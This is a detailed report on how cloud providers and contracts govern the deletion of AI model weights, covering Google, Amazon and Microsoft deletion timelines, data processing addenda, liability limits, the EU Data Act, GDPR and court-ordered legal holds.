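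Microsoft sets a 30-day maximum on how long it retains content that an active customer deletes from Microsoft 365, its office software. This limit doesn't apply to Azure, where a lab would keep its checkpoints, but it shows that a provider can commit to a deletion deadline for active customers.

### Oracle and the GPU clouds

Oracle has the largest of OpenAI's reported computing contracts, and Anthropic's smaller suppliers include CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, which specialize in renting out GPUs. Amazon's and Microsoft's deletion figures don't apply to any of these providers. What happens to a deleted checkpoint depends on the provider's storage software, its encryption and what its staff do between customers, even if it uses the same Nvidia chips as Amazon. A lab therefore needs each provider's current terms for each service it uses.

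Some common assurances are also weaker for large training contracts than for ordinary cloud use. Amazon wipes a volume just before someone else uses it, and Azure overwrites old data as new data comes in. But if a lab rents an entire cluster for several years, there may be no next customer until the contract ends. A provider could keep its promise to wipe every machine between customers and still leave an old checkpoint on a disk for years.

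In that situation the lab is well placed to wipe the disks itself, since it controls the machines. But failures often interrupt large training runs, as Meta found with Llama 3, and when a broken machine drops out of the cluster, the lab's engineers may lose access before they can erase anything. The provider may then repair the machine, move its drives or send parts back to the manufacturer.

Amazon's Nitro documents are a useful guide to what a lab should ask any of these companies. The lab needs to know whether the internal drives encrypt everything by default, and whether a machine failure destroys the keys as a normal shutdown does. It should also ask how the provider clears GPU memory and checks firmware before another customer gets the machine. If the provider also runs the shared file system, the lab needs a maximum time for removing deleted files from it, and a separate maximum for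 backups.

Some deletion terms may be negotiable. A lab that rents a whole data center can ask for a wiping procedure that a customer renting eight GPUs for a weekend could not. A GPU cloud's public documentation might therefore understate what its largest customers get, but outsiders can't tell whether private contracts add anything.

### The published figures side by side

The table compares Google, Amazon and Microsoft. "None given" means that the provider gives no figure in the documents discussed here, not that the data stays forever.

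| What starts deletion | Recovery period | Maximum for active systems | Maximum for backups | Method | Date of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: deleting an object | 7 days by default; the lab can choose 0, or 7 to 90 | None given; "generally" about two months | 180 days for the whole process | Cryptographic erasure and overwriting | May 2024 |
| Amazon: deleting an S3 object | None given, unless versioning is on | None given; access ends within seconds | None given | Removal of the name mapping, then reuse of the space | October 2016 |
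| Amazon: deleting an EBS volume | None given | None given; Amazon wipes before reuse | None given; the lab deletes its own snapshots | Zeros or pseudorandom data | Undated |
| Amazon: stopping a machine with internal NVMe drives | None | Immediate | None given | Destruction of the key | Undated |
| Amazon: closing an account | 90 days | None given | None given | Not specified | Undated |
| Azure: deleting a file | None, unless soft deletion or versioning is on | None given; "rarely more than two days" | None given | Removal of the pointer, then overwriting | March 2017 |
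| Azure: deleting a storage account | Two weeks | None given | None given | As for a file | March 2017 |
| Microsoft: ending a subscription | 90 days; 30 to 90 on Azure's cancellation page | 90 days after the retention period | The same 90 days | Deletion, with overwriting before reuse | Undated |

Only Google and Microsoft give a maximum deletion time that covers backups. Both maximums are 180 days, but Google counts from when the lab deletes something, while Microsoft counts from when the subscription ends. A lab that deletes one checkpoint and stays on Azure therefore has no published date by which the last copy will be gone.

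The blanks for Amazon's backups may mean that Amazon has no backup copy of a deleted checkpoint to expire, which would be better for the lab than Google's 180 days. Google keeps backup snapshots, whereas Amazon describes protecting S3 objects by storing them redundantly and repairing damaged copies. Hartman also warns customers not to assume that a provider backs up their data unless the contract says so. But Amazon doesn't state in these documents that it keeps no backups, and a lab can't treat a missing figure as a promise that none exist.

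Even the firm figures describe only how a provider intends its systems to behave. A lab can use them to choose where to store a dangerous model and which settings to change before deleting it, but not to confirm that a particular 14 TB checkpoint was deleted on schedule, because a provider writes the same page for every customer and every file.

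## What the contracts promise about deleting model weights

Google's standard contract sets a 180-day limit for erasing files that current customers delete, but the period starts later than Google's technical page suggests. Microsoft sets a deadline only for customers who leave, and Amazon's standard terms set none.

Most of the relevant promises are in a data processing addendum (DPA), an annex to the main contract about how the provider handles, secures and deletes data. Providers write DPAs largely to satisfy privacy laws, which protect information about people. Labs usually delete weights for reasons unrelated to privacy, so they have to check whether the deletion clauses cover weights.

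### Whether weights count as the customer's data

The deletion clauses in Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* apply to "Customer Data". For Google's cloud platform, this means data the customer provides through its account and any data the customer derives from it by using the platform. If a lab uploads training text and trains a model on Google's chips, the weights should count as derived data. If the lab trained the model elsewhere and copied it to Google, the weights are data it provided.

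Labs also train models on text that other models wrote, or on a model's own attempts at a task. That probably makes no difference. If the lab generated the text on Google's machines, it used a model it had uploaded or trained there, so the text also derives from the lab's data. The optimizer's running averages come from the same calculation as the weights, so they should count too.

But Google uses this definition only if the main agreement doesn't have its own, so a lab that negotiated its agreement has to check that agreement first.

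In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) defines "Your Content" as whatever the customer transfers to its services, plus any "computational results" that the customer derives from it. This definition easily covers model weights. Amazon uses the same phrase in its privacy FAQ, but in the customer agreement it is part of a contract. In its separate service terms, AWS (2026) excludes labels such as resource names and tags from the definition, so if an engineer names a bucket after a secret model, Amazon could keep the name after deleting the weights.

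Amazon's DPA is much narrower. It applies only when customers use AWS services to process personal data, and *Privacy Features of AWS Services* explains that "customer data" means the personal data a customer uploads. AWS's *Data Processing Terms* (2019), drafted in 2016, already had this limit. AWS (2025) kept it in the DPA for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud run by EU-based staff.

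Weights seem to fall outside this definition for two reasons. They are learned numbers rather than information about a person, and a lab that trained its model on AWS never uploaded them. The lab could argue that a model contains personal data if it can recite someone's home address, but it would still have to show that it "uploaded" weights that Amazon's machines computed.

So some of Amazon's clearest written promises don't cover weights. In the sovereign-cloud DPA, for example, Amazon agrees to delete Customer Data at the customer's request, and to erase or destroy storage devices that held it before disposing of them. Amazon's storage systems almost certainly can't distinguish a shard of weights from a list of names and addresses, and probably treat both the same way. But the gap in the contract matters if something goes wrong and the lab wants to enforce those promises.

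Microsoft's definition is harder to apply because it doesn't mention data that the customer derives or computes. In the April 2025 edition of its DPA, Microsoft (2025) defines Customer Data as data and software that the customer provides "through use of the Online Service". On the most natural reading, a lab has arguably provided a checkpoint to Microsoft when the lab's training program writes the file to Azure storage.

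Microsoft's lawyers could respond by citing the definition of "Preview Data", which covers trials of unfinished products. It includes data "generated through Customer's use" of the trial, so they could argue that Microsoft knew how to include generated data when it wanted to. But the same sentence describes Customer Data as something a customer can generate, which helps the lab. The lab would probably win this argument, but it would do better to add a sentence to its own contract that settles the point.

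Microsoft's *Licensing Resources and Documents* dates the latest edition November 2026, so the wording for new customers may differ from the April 2025 text. The April 2025 text would still apply to any active subscription that a customer bought or renewed while that edition was current.

None of the three companies defines "delete" in these documents. If encrypted pieces of a checkpoint were still on Google's disks on day 181 but Google had destroyed the keys, Google could fairly claim to have kept its promise. If the keys also still existed, and Google had only removed the file from its index, the lab would have a much better case that Google had broken its promise.

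### When Google's 180 days start

Clause 6.1 of Google's addendum covers deletion during the contract. If a customer deletes data and can't recover it, Google treats the deletion as an instruction to remove the data from its systems. Google must do so "as soon as reasonably practicable" and within 180 days at most, unless the law requires it to keep the data.

Google's technical page leaves open whether the 180 days include the soft-delete period, but clause 6.1 suggests that they don't. The lab can still restore the checkpoint during soft deletion, so the instruction hasn't taken effect and the 180 days haven't started. On this reading, the deadline is day 187 with the default soft-delete period of 7 days and day 270 with the maximum of 90 days.

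The contract is firmer than the technical page, though, because the 180 days are a "maximum period" in a binding document.

A lab's lawyer could argue that the 180 days start with the delete command. Google describes the customer's "use" of the service to delete data as the instruction, and that happens on day 0. Google also explicitly adds a recovery period before the 180 days in clause 6.2, which covers the end of the contract, but not in clause 6.1. On this reading, though, it's hard to see why Google included the condition about recovery. A lab with a dangerous model should plan for the later date.

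The condition also matters if a lab forgets its other bucket settings. With Object Versioning on, the 180 days don't start until the lab has also deleted the older version, and a retention lock delays the start until the lock ends. A checkpoint could stay on Google's disks for years without Google breaching the contract, because under clause 6.1 the lab has not yet told Google to delete it.

The words "as soon as reasonably practicable" give the lab some protection before the deadline. If Google could easily delete a checkpoint in two months and left it until day 179 for no reason, it would be in breach. But Google decides how often its garbage collection runs, and the lab would need Google's internal records to show that Google could have deleted the checkpoint sooner.

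When the contract ends, clause 6.2 applies to everything the lab left behind, including existing copies. Google can keep the data for a recovery period of up to 30 days and then has another 180 days to delete it, or 210 days in total. The count starts at the end of the "Term", which includes any time when Google has suspended the service and any transition period when it keeps the service running after termination. If a lab's contract ends in January but Google keeps the service running until April while the lab moves out, the 210 days start in April.

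Clause 6.3 can delay deletion much further. Suppose a lab has one agreement for a training cluster that ends in December 2027 and another for general cloud services that ends in December 2030. If Google handles a checkpoint under both, the deletion instruction takes effect only when the later agreement ends, which moves the deadline from July 2028 to July 2031.

This is sensible for most customers, who would not want Google to delete files they were still using because one of several contracts had ended. A lab can avoid the delay by deleting the checkpoint itself, under clause 6.1, before the cluster agreement ends.

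Google's addendum stays in force until Google has deleted all the customer's data, even if the main agreement has already ended. Google must therefore keep protecting the data and limiting staff access to it for as long as any copy remains.

### Google's exceptions for particular products

Some Google products have their own terms:

- On Bare Metal Solution, where customers rent whole machines, Google drops its promise to encrypt data and makes encryption the customer's job. The 180-day limit still applies, but a lab that didn't encrypt its own disks can't rely on cryptographic erasure.
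- With NetApp Volumes, a rented file system, the data is on servers that belong to the storage company NetApp. Google promises to remain fully liable for the work it subcontracts, so the lab can still make its claim against Google.
- Google Distributed Cloud connected is equipment that Google installs outside its own data centers. At the end of the contract, Google has 180 days to delete the data from the equipment, with no 30-day recovery period first.
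- Under the terms for a firewall product, Cloud NGFW Enterprise, Google can keep a file that the customer submitted for technical support if the firewall has marked it as a threat, unless the file contains personal data. This is very unlikely to affect a checkpoint of several terabytes. But it is a case where Google's contract gives less protection to data that isn't about people, and weights would usually be in that group.

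The addendum also contractually requires Google to erase each retired disk before it leaves the premises, have at least two independent validators check the result, and log it under the disk's serial number. If a disk is too broken to erase, Google has to store it securely until it can destroy it. Google can change these measures as long as the change doesn't materially weaken security, and it would presumably use this provision to justify moving from overwriting to cryptographic erasure.

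### What Amazon and Microsoft owe

In its customer agreement, Amazon promises that for 30 days after the agreement ends, AWS will not remove the customer's content because of the termination. Customers that have paid their bills can collect their files during this time. Amazon isn't obliged to delete anything when the 30 days are over. It also doesn't have to wait 30 days if it ended the agreement for cause, for example because the customer broke the terms.

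A single sentence in the service terms requires AWS to delete a customer's content after the customer closes its account, "in accordance with the technical documentation applicable to the Services". That documentation sets no deadline, so the lab has a contractual right to deletion but no date after which Amazon would clearly be in breach.

Even this covers only closed accounts. If a lab deletes a checkpoint from S3 but keeps its account, neither the customer agreement nor the service terms that apply to all of Amazon's services require Amazon to erase the checkpoint within any particular time.

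The DPA wouldn't set a deadline either, even if the lab could show that its weights were personal data. In the sovereign-cloud version, AWS agrees to delete Customer Data on request until 90 days after the contract ends, but it doesn't say how quickly. Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts* includes an AWS clause with a similar promise, also without a deadline. The sovereign-cloud DPA also makes customers responsible for taking the steps they consider adequate to delete their data, and for closing their accounts within those 90 days.

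Amazon's customer agreement is also weak on any copy that outlasts the contract. Amazon promises to help secure the customer's content and not to access or disclose it, but the section containing those promises isn't listed among the parts that continue after termination. The promises would still apply while the lab uses the service to retrieve its files. For a leftover copy six months later, the lab would have to rely on a surviving clause under which Amazon gains no rights to the content, or on trade-secret law. Amazon may well protect the copy anyway, but Google's addendum is clearly better on this point.

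Microsoft promises that customers can access, extract and delete their data throughout a subscription, but it doesn't commit to a date by which it will erase what they delete. For data that remains when a subscription ends, the DPA makes the timetable on Microsoft's technical page (90 days plus another 90) binding, except for free trials and LinkedIn services. The DPA doesn't offer a faster route for customers that want their files destroyed.

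The table shows the latest deletion dates under the standard contracts, leaving aside any legal duty to keep the data.

| What the lab does | Latest deletion date |
|---|---|
| Google: deletes an object with soft delete off | Day 180 |
| Google: deletes an object with the default soft-delete setting | Day 187 |
| Google: deletes an object with the longest soft-delete setting | Day 270 |
| Google: lets the contract end | 210 days after the end of the term, or later if another agreement covers the data |
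| Amazon: deletes an object | None |
| Amazon: closes its account | None; the documentation has deletion start after day 90 |
| Microsoft: deletes a file during a subscription | None |
| Microsoft: lets the subscription end | Day 180 |

### What a lab could claim

If Amazon fails to erase a copy of a deleted model and a thief takes it, the lab's main losses would be the value of the weights and the revenue it loses to whoever runs the stolen copy. Amazon's customer agreement excludes liability for "the value of Your Content", for lost profits, revenues, customers, opportunities or goodwill, and for indirect losses of any kind. The lab might still recover some direct costs, such as the bill for investigating the theft.

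Amazon then caps any remaining damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the claim. For a lab as large as Anthropic, which has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon, a year's fees could be billions of dollars. But if the leftover copy was in S3, the cap would presumably count only the lab's S3 fees, not its chip fees. The exclusions probably matter more than the cap because they remove the largest losses before the cap applies.

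The lab could also owe Amazon money. The agreement requires customers to cover Amazon's losses from third parties' claims about the customer's use of its services, and the cap doesn't limit this duty. If criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued Amazon, Amazon might try to make the lab cover its losses. It's unclear whether that would work if Amazon's failure to delete the weights had caused the theft.

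Customers in the EU have better terms. The exclusions and the cap don't limit Amazon's liability to them for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and these customers don't have to cover losses that Amazon caused through either. A French lab could therefore claim the value of its weights if it proved gross negligence, but this would be hard because an ordinary bug in Amazon's deletion software probably wouldn't be enough.

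Amazon applies this exception based on the country of the customer's account, not where the data is stored. The account's country usually depends on the customer's tax registration or billing address. An American lab that stores its weights in Frankfurt doesn't get the exception, because its contract is with Amazon's US company under Washington State law.

A lab that discovered a leftover copy of its weights before anyone stole it would care more about getting an order to destroy the copy than about damages. Disputes with Amazon's US company go to arbitration, and the arbitrator can issue an injunction. Either side can also ask a court to stop the misuse of its intellectual property. Terminating the contract would help much less, because the copy would remain on Amazon's systems.

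The lab can ask for an order only if it knows that the copy exists, though, and the provider may not have to tell it. Google has to notify customers of a "Data Incident", which it defines as a security breach that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of data, or to unauthorized access or disclosure. A checkpoint that is still on a disk after the deletion deadline doesn't meet this definition unless someone gains unauthorized access to it. Microsoft and Amazon define security incidents in much the same way. A provider that noticed it had missed a deletion deadline could therefore stay silent without breaching its notification clause.

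Google's addendum has no separate penalty for missing the 180-day deadline. Google's limits on liability are in section 12 of its main terms, according to Google Cloud's change log. Some terms, including the governing law, depend on the customer's billing address, according to Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications*. Two labs with the same deletion clause could therefore have different remedies.

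Microsoft's DPA disclaims all liability for "the deletion of Customer Data" carried out as the DPA describes. The disclaimer seems meant to protect Microsoft from customers who wanted their files back, and it would be hard to apply to a failure to delete. The DPA is only an annex, so a lab would also have to check its main agreement with Microsoft for a limit on damages.

A contractual promise is also worth less if the provider goes bankrupt. In the sovereign-cloud DPA, Amazon agrees to tell creditors and the bankruptcy trustee that Customer Data belongs to the customer. Amazon is very unlikely to go bankrupt, and the promise covers only personal data. A lab that rents from a young GPU cloud has more reason to ask for such a clause, which would need to cover weights.

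### How the promises can change

Amazon can change its customer agreement at any time by posting a new version on its website. The new terms apply immediately, and a customer accepts them by continuing to use the service. A lab that objects to the new terms must therefore stop using the service, which is hard to do in the middle of a training run.

Amazon's customer agreement has no notice period for edits to the technical documentation, even though Amazon's duty to delete a closed account depends on that documentation. By contrast, Amazon has to give 30 days' notice before raising prices, 90 days before making an adverse change to its service guarantees, and in most cases 12 months before withdrawing an important function that a customer is using. A lab should probably save a dated copy of the documentation on the day it closes an account.

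In a signed agreement with Google (2023), changes to the main contract took effect at the customer's next order term, and material changes to most of the online terms took effect 30 days after notice, but changes to the data processing addendum took effect immediately.

In August 2020, Google Cloud's data terms limited how Google could change them. They listed several grounds for changes, one of which allowed a commercially reasonable change if it didn't weaken overall security, loosen the restrictions on processing personal data, or otherwise have a material adverse effect on the customer's rights. Doubling the 180 days to 360 would probably have failed that test.

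Microsoft's terms are the most stable. The DPA in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription applies until the subscription ends. Microsoft can add terms for new features, but they bind only customers who use those features. It can also change or withdraw a product in a country where government rules make it difficult to offer. Otherwise, a lab with a three-year subscription should know its deletion terms for all three years, although those terms set no deadline for erasing files the lab deletes during the subscription.

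### The contracts that labs negotiate

The largest labs almost certainly don't rely on standard terms alone. A contract as large as a $110 billion commitment to Amazon has its own negotiated terms for prices, capacity and delivery dates, and it may also have its own terms for deletion.

The standard documents can still affect such a contract. Amazon wrote its service terms to apply to customers with other agreements too, and the terms cover "Company Content" and "Customer Content" as well as "Your Content". The sentence that refers deletion to the technical documentation would probably still apply unless the negotiated agreement overrides it.

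A better deletion clause may also not hold if the lab puts it in the wrong document. Google's addendum prevails if it conflicts with the rest of the agreement. If Google agreed in the main contract to delete weights within 30 days, it could later argue that the addendum's 180 days override this. The lab would answer that the clauses don't conflict, since Google can satisfy both by deleting within 30 days, but the lab could avoid the dispute by amending the addendum itself. Microsoft's DPA also takes priority over the customer's other agreements. Under Amazon's customer agreement, Amazon isn't bound by extra terms that a customer adds to an order or an invoicing form.

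A lab with enough bargaining power could fix most of the problems in the standard terms. The contract could name weights, checkpoints and optimizer files, count the deletion period from the delete command, and set a much shorter deadline for destroying the keys than for overwriting the disks. It could also require the provider to report a missed deadline and remove the exclusion for the value of the content. Providers might resist removing the exclusion most strongly, since nobody knows what a frontier model's weights are worth to a thief and the claim could be very large.

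Outsiders have little chance of finding out what the parties agreed. Amazon's standard terms classify even the existence of negotiations with a customer as confidential. The customer can't make public statements about the agreement and must keep Amazon's confidential information secret until five years after the contract ends. A negotiated contract may have different confidentiality terms, but neither side has an obvious reason to publish the security clauses.

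Securities filings are a possible exception, because listed companies in the United States generally have to file contracts that are material to their business, though they can black out some sensitive terms. A filed contract could show whether the definition of the customer's data includes weights and whether there is a special deletion clause. The company might black out the number of days until deletion, and details in separate technical schedules might not appear.

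The standard terms are a reasonable guide for a small lab that signs up online. For Anthropic or OpenAI, they show only what each provider offers customers that don't negotiate. Anthropic's filing lists its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft to the nearest $100 million, but a reader can't tell from those figures whether any of the money bought a shorter deletion deadline.

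## Laws that require erasure and orders that stop it

Since September 2025, EU law has required cloud providers to promise full erasure to customers who leave. The promise should cover model weights even if they contain no personal data, but it has no deadline and may not apply to the largest training clusters. Courts can order a company to keep data it had promised to delete.

### The erasure clause in the EU Data Act

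The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) is partly meant to make changing cloud providers easier. Among other terms, Article 25 requires cloud contracts to include a clause "guaranteeing full erasure" of a customer's data after the customer switches to another provider or to its own machines.

A lab that leaves under these rules first gives notice, and the contract can't require more than two months' notice. The provider then has up to 30 days to help the lab move its files, while the service keeps running. The lab then has a retrieval period of at least 30 days to collect anything it left behind. The duty to erase begins only when the retrieval period ends, which is about four months after the lab gives notice if the notice period is the longest allowed.

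If the provider can justify its claim that completing the move within 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. If it takes all seven, erasure would start about ten months after the notice. The lab can also extend the time for the move once, by as long as it thinks it needs.

Article 25 sets no deadline for completing erasure, doesn't define erasure, and doesn't mention backups or encryption keys. Google's 180 days could therefore satisfy it, and perhaps so could Amazon's undated promise. But the word "full" should at least prevent a provider from keeping a readable copy in an old snapshot indefinitely.

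A lab that only wants its data deleted can ask for erasure instead of a switch. The contract then ends with the notice period, so erasure could begin after two months at most. The erasure guarantee is untidily drafted for this case, because it applies only if "the switching process has been completed successfully", and this lab isn't switching. A provider that relied on that wording to avoid erasing the data would have a weak case, since Article 25 also requires the contract to let customers choose erasure.

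Either way, the lab can delete its own files on the first day, so the clause matters mainly for the provider's replicas and backups.

The Act's erasure requirement doesn't help a lab that deletes one checkpoint and stays with its provider, the case in which Amazon's and Microsoft's standard contracts are weakest. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, moving one service out of a larger contract can count as switching. A lab could partly get around the problem by moving its object storage to another provider, continuing to rent chips from the first, and claiming erasure of everything in the old storage. Few labs would do this to delete a single file, but it could be useful to one that already planned to move its storage.

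### Whether the Act covers weights

The erasure clause has to cover "exportable data" and "digital assets". Exportable data is the input and output data that the customer's use of the service generates, directly or indirectly. Weights trained on a rented machine fit this description well, and weights that the lab uploads should count as input. Unlike Amazon's data processing addendum, the switching rules apply to both personal and non-personal data.

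The erasure clause is slightly narrower and covers what the customer generated directly or what relates to the customer directly. Weights probably count as directly generated, because the lab wrote or chose the training program and ran it to produce them. A provider could still argue that they are an indirect product, since the program computed them on the provider's chips.

The Act's definition of exportable data excludes the trade secrets and intellectual property of the provider or a third party, but still includes a lab's own secrets. The exclusion could matter to a company that licenses and fine-tunes another lab's model, because the fine-tuned weights may contain that lab's trade secrets. The European Union wrote the exclusion to limit what a departing customer can take, but it also limits what the provider has to erase, because the same definition applies to both.

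"Digital assets" probably fills that gap. The term covers anything in digital form that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the provider. A license from the other lab would give the customer that right. A model that the customer can use only through the provider's own service would not qualify, but then the customer has no copy of its own to erase.

### Dedicated clusters and custom-built services

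The Act may not cover the service on which a frontier lab trains. It applies to a "data processing service", which gives customers on-demand access to a "shared pool" of computing resources that they can quickly take up and release. An ordinary storage bucket clearly qualifies, but a lab that rents an entire data center for five years, after months of negotiation, shares its machines with nobody and can't easily give them back.

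The provider could argue that such a contract is closer to a lease of equipment. The lab could reply that servers and storage are the resources the Act describes, and that the provider runs them with the same software as its public cloud. *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the definition as unclear and its scope as contested, with disagreement over whether to look at the underlying infrastructure or at the service the customer receives. The answer could decide whether the erasure duty covers the places where most frontier checkpoints are made.

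Article 31's exemption for custom-built services is less of a threat. It applies to services whose main features the provider mostly built for one customer and doesn't sell widely from its catalog. It frees the provider from the ban on switching charges, from helping the customer reach equivalent performance elsewhere, and from some compatibility rules. It doesn't cover Article 25, so the contract for a custom-built training platform still needs an erasure clause.

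None of the Act's switching rules apply to trials, where a customer uses a non-production version of a service for a limited time for testing and evaluation. If a lab loaded a real checkpoint onto a provider's new chips in such a trial, the Act wouldn't require the provider to erase it afterwards. The provider has to tell the customer before signing which duties don't apply, and the lab could then ask for its own deletion clause or test with a model it doesn't need to protect.

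### Proposed changes to the Act

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Data Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June of that year, would remove the erasure clause from some older contracts. It would exempt two groups of services from nearly all the switching rules if the customer signed by 12 September 2025:

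- services that the provider has mostly adapted to one customer's needs
- services from small and medium-sized providers and "small mid-caps", the next size up

Neither exemption applies to infrastructure services such as rented servers and networks. A lab that rents bare chips from a small GPU cloud would keep its right to an erasure clause. If the lab also used that company's managed training software under a contract from 2024, it might lose the right for that service. Checkpoints often pass through both services, so the lab would have to find out which one held each copy.

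The Council of the EU was due to approve the draft in June 2026, but eight member states led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council agreed on a position on 21 October, as announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides agree, the 2023 text applies to old and new contracts.

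### When privacy law covers a model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains an older deletion duty. The GDPR distinguishes the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a lab stores personal data on a rented cloud, it is usually the controller and the provider is its processor.

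Under Article 28(3)(g) of the GDPR, the contract between a controller and a processor must require the processor to delete or return all personal data when the service ends, as the controller chooses, and to delete existing copies. During the service, the processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, which is probably why Google's addendum treats a deletion as an "instruction". The article doesn't set a number of days for deletion during or after the service. It also gives the controller audit rights.

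All of this applies to model weights only if they contain personal data. In an opinion of 17 December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case (EDPB, 2024).

The test has two parts. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that a model is anonymous only if both of these are "insignificant":

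1. the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model directly, including by probabilistic methods
2. the likelihood of obtaining such data by asking the model questions

A model has to pass both parts. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for home addresses may help with the second, but it does less for the first, because someone who has the weights can analyze them directly or remove the refusals. Mondaq calls the test a high bar. A large language model trained on much of the public web would probably have trouble passing, since such models can repeat passages from their training text. A model trained only on protein structures should pass easily.

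To use the GDPR against a provider that kept its weights, a lab would have to argue that people can extract personal data from its model. But labs have good reasons to tell regulators the opposite, because a model that contains personal data exposes them to complaints and requests from everyone whose data it has memorized. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* explains that an anonymity assessment should document the likelihood of extraction. If the lab's own assessment concluded that the model is anonymous, the provider could use it against the lab.

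The law is simpler for training data. If a lab keeps chat logs or scraped web pages in the same bucket as its checkpoints, the provider has to delete any personal data in those files, whatever the legal status of the weights.

The law has changed since the 2024 opinion. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court considered data with the names removed. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that under the ruling and the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymization, the same data can be personal for one organization but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the law firm groups processors with the controller they work for, so if the weights are personal data for the lab, the cloud provider still has its duty, even though it normally doesn't know what a customer's files contain.

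The Council wants to write this approach into the GDPR. Lewis Silkin and The Brussels Times report that its text keeps the current definition of personal data. The privacy group noyb still thinks that pseudonyms such as user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the law, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. This dispute is serious for online tracking but matters less here, because a model that can output a person's name and address has memorized more than a pseudonym.

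Another part of the same proposal could matter more because, as noyb reads it, it would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. If that became law, a lab could admit with less risk that its weights contain personal data, and could more comfortably rely on Article 28.

### Labs outside the EU

The Data Act applies to providers "irrespective of their place of establishment" if they serve customers in the EU. A French lab can therefore rely on it against Amazon, Google or a small American GPU cloud, wherever the weights are stored. Whether an American lab can do the same seems to depend largely on which of its companies signs the contract, because the Act defines the customer as the party in the contractual relationship, so storing the weights in Frankfurt probably isn't enough by itself to qualify.

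The GDPR covers processors established in the EU, even when they work for a foreign company. It also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A US lab with European chatbot users may therefore be a controller under the GDPR wherever it keeps the model.

The table shows the likely position for a service that falls under the Data Act.

| Who signs the contract, and where the weights are | Data Act erasure clause | GDPR deletion duty, if the weights contain personal data |
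|---|---|---|
| An EU lab, anywhere | Yes | Yes |
| A US lab's EU subsidiary, anywhere | Probably | Probably |
| A US lab, in the EU | Doubtful | Possibly, through the provider's EU operations or the lab's European users |
| A US lab, in the US | No | Possibly, if the lab has European users |

A lab entitled to an erasure clause may be unable to enforce that right itself. *From hitch to switch*, by the law firm Kennedys, argues that business customers have no direct right of action against providers under the Data Act. National authorities enforce it instead, with fines that each member state sets. The lab should still be able to sue for breach if the clause is in its contract, but if the provider left it out, the lab may have to complain to a regulator and wait for it to act.

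### Orders to keep data

A legal hold is a duty to keep data that might be evidence, even if its owner would otherwise delete it. In the United States, the duty can begin before any judge is involved, once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit.

Model weights could easily become evidence in a lawsuit or investigation. A publisher that accuses a lab of training on its books may want to test whether an early checkpoint can reproduce them, and after a serious accident, investigators may want the exact version of the model that caused it. A lab that deleted a dangerous model in either situation could be penalized for destroying evidence, even if it did so for genuine safety reasons.

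If the hold applies to the lab, the lab knows about it and must stop deleting, which includes turning off any script that automatically clears old checkpoints. The provider then receives no delete command, so Google's 180-day deletion period doesn't start.

If the hold applies to the provider, the lab may not know about it. US investigators can ask a provider to preserve a customer's data while they seek a court order for it. The lab might then delete a checkpoint, see it disappear from the console, and believe deletion was under way while the provider kept a copy. Clause 6.1 of Google's addendum allows Google to keep such a copy.

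European law puts some limits on foreign orders. The GDPR's exception covers only data that EU or member-state law requires the processor to keep, so an American order wouldn't excuse a provider from Article 28. For non-personal data held in the EU, Article 32 of the Data Act makes a foreign order to hand over or give access to data enforceable only under an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. If there is no agreement and complying would risk breaking EU or national law, the provider can comply only when the foreign legal system meets several conditions, including that the order be specific and give reasons and that a court be able to review the provider's objections.

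Article 32 also requires the provider to tell the customer about a foreign authority's request for access before complying, except that a law-enforcement request can stay secret for as long as necessary to keep the investigation effective. So the lab might hear about a civil regulator's demand in time to object, but not about a criminal investigation.

These rules cover access and transfer, so they might not apply to an order that only told a provider to keep a checkpoint in Frankfurt without handing it over. A lab that wants to know about such orders should have a contract that requires the provider to report any hold on the lab's data, unless the law forbids disclosure, and to resume deletion as soon as the hold ends.

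### The New York Times order

A court can override a deletion promise, as happened in The New York Times's copyright infringement suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users, but OpenAI's policy was to erase a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further order from the court.

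The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and most use of OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose logs OpenAI didn't store. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement the court approved in October, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

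Because of the lawsuit, millions of people who had never heard of it had their conversations kept for months after deleting them. Zero-retention customers avoided this because they had no stored conversations to preserve. A lab has to store a model it is still using, but it can avoid accumulating hundreds of old checkpoints that a future legal hold might require it to keep.

The order concerned chat logs rather than weights, and it applied to OpenAI, not to a company that rented it storage. A hold on weights would be riskier in one respect, since a single leaked checkpoint gives away the entire model, but it might be easier to manage. A lab could ask the court to let it keep one encrypted copy offline and delete the rest, including those on rented clouds. The publisher's experts could still test that copy, and the cloud provider's staff would no longer have access to one they could steal.

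## What a lab can see after it deletes, and what auditors check

A lab that deletes a checkpoint can watch roughly the first week of the process and almost nothing after that. The provider destroys the keys, clears the disks and lets the backups expire on systems the lab can't inspect. For those stages, the lab depends mainly on auditors the provider chooses.

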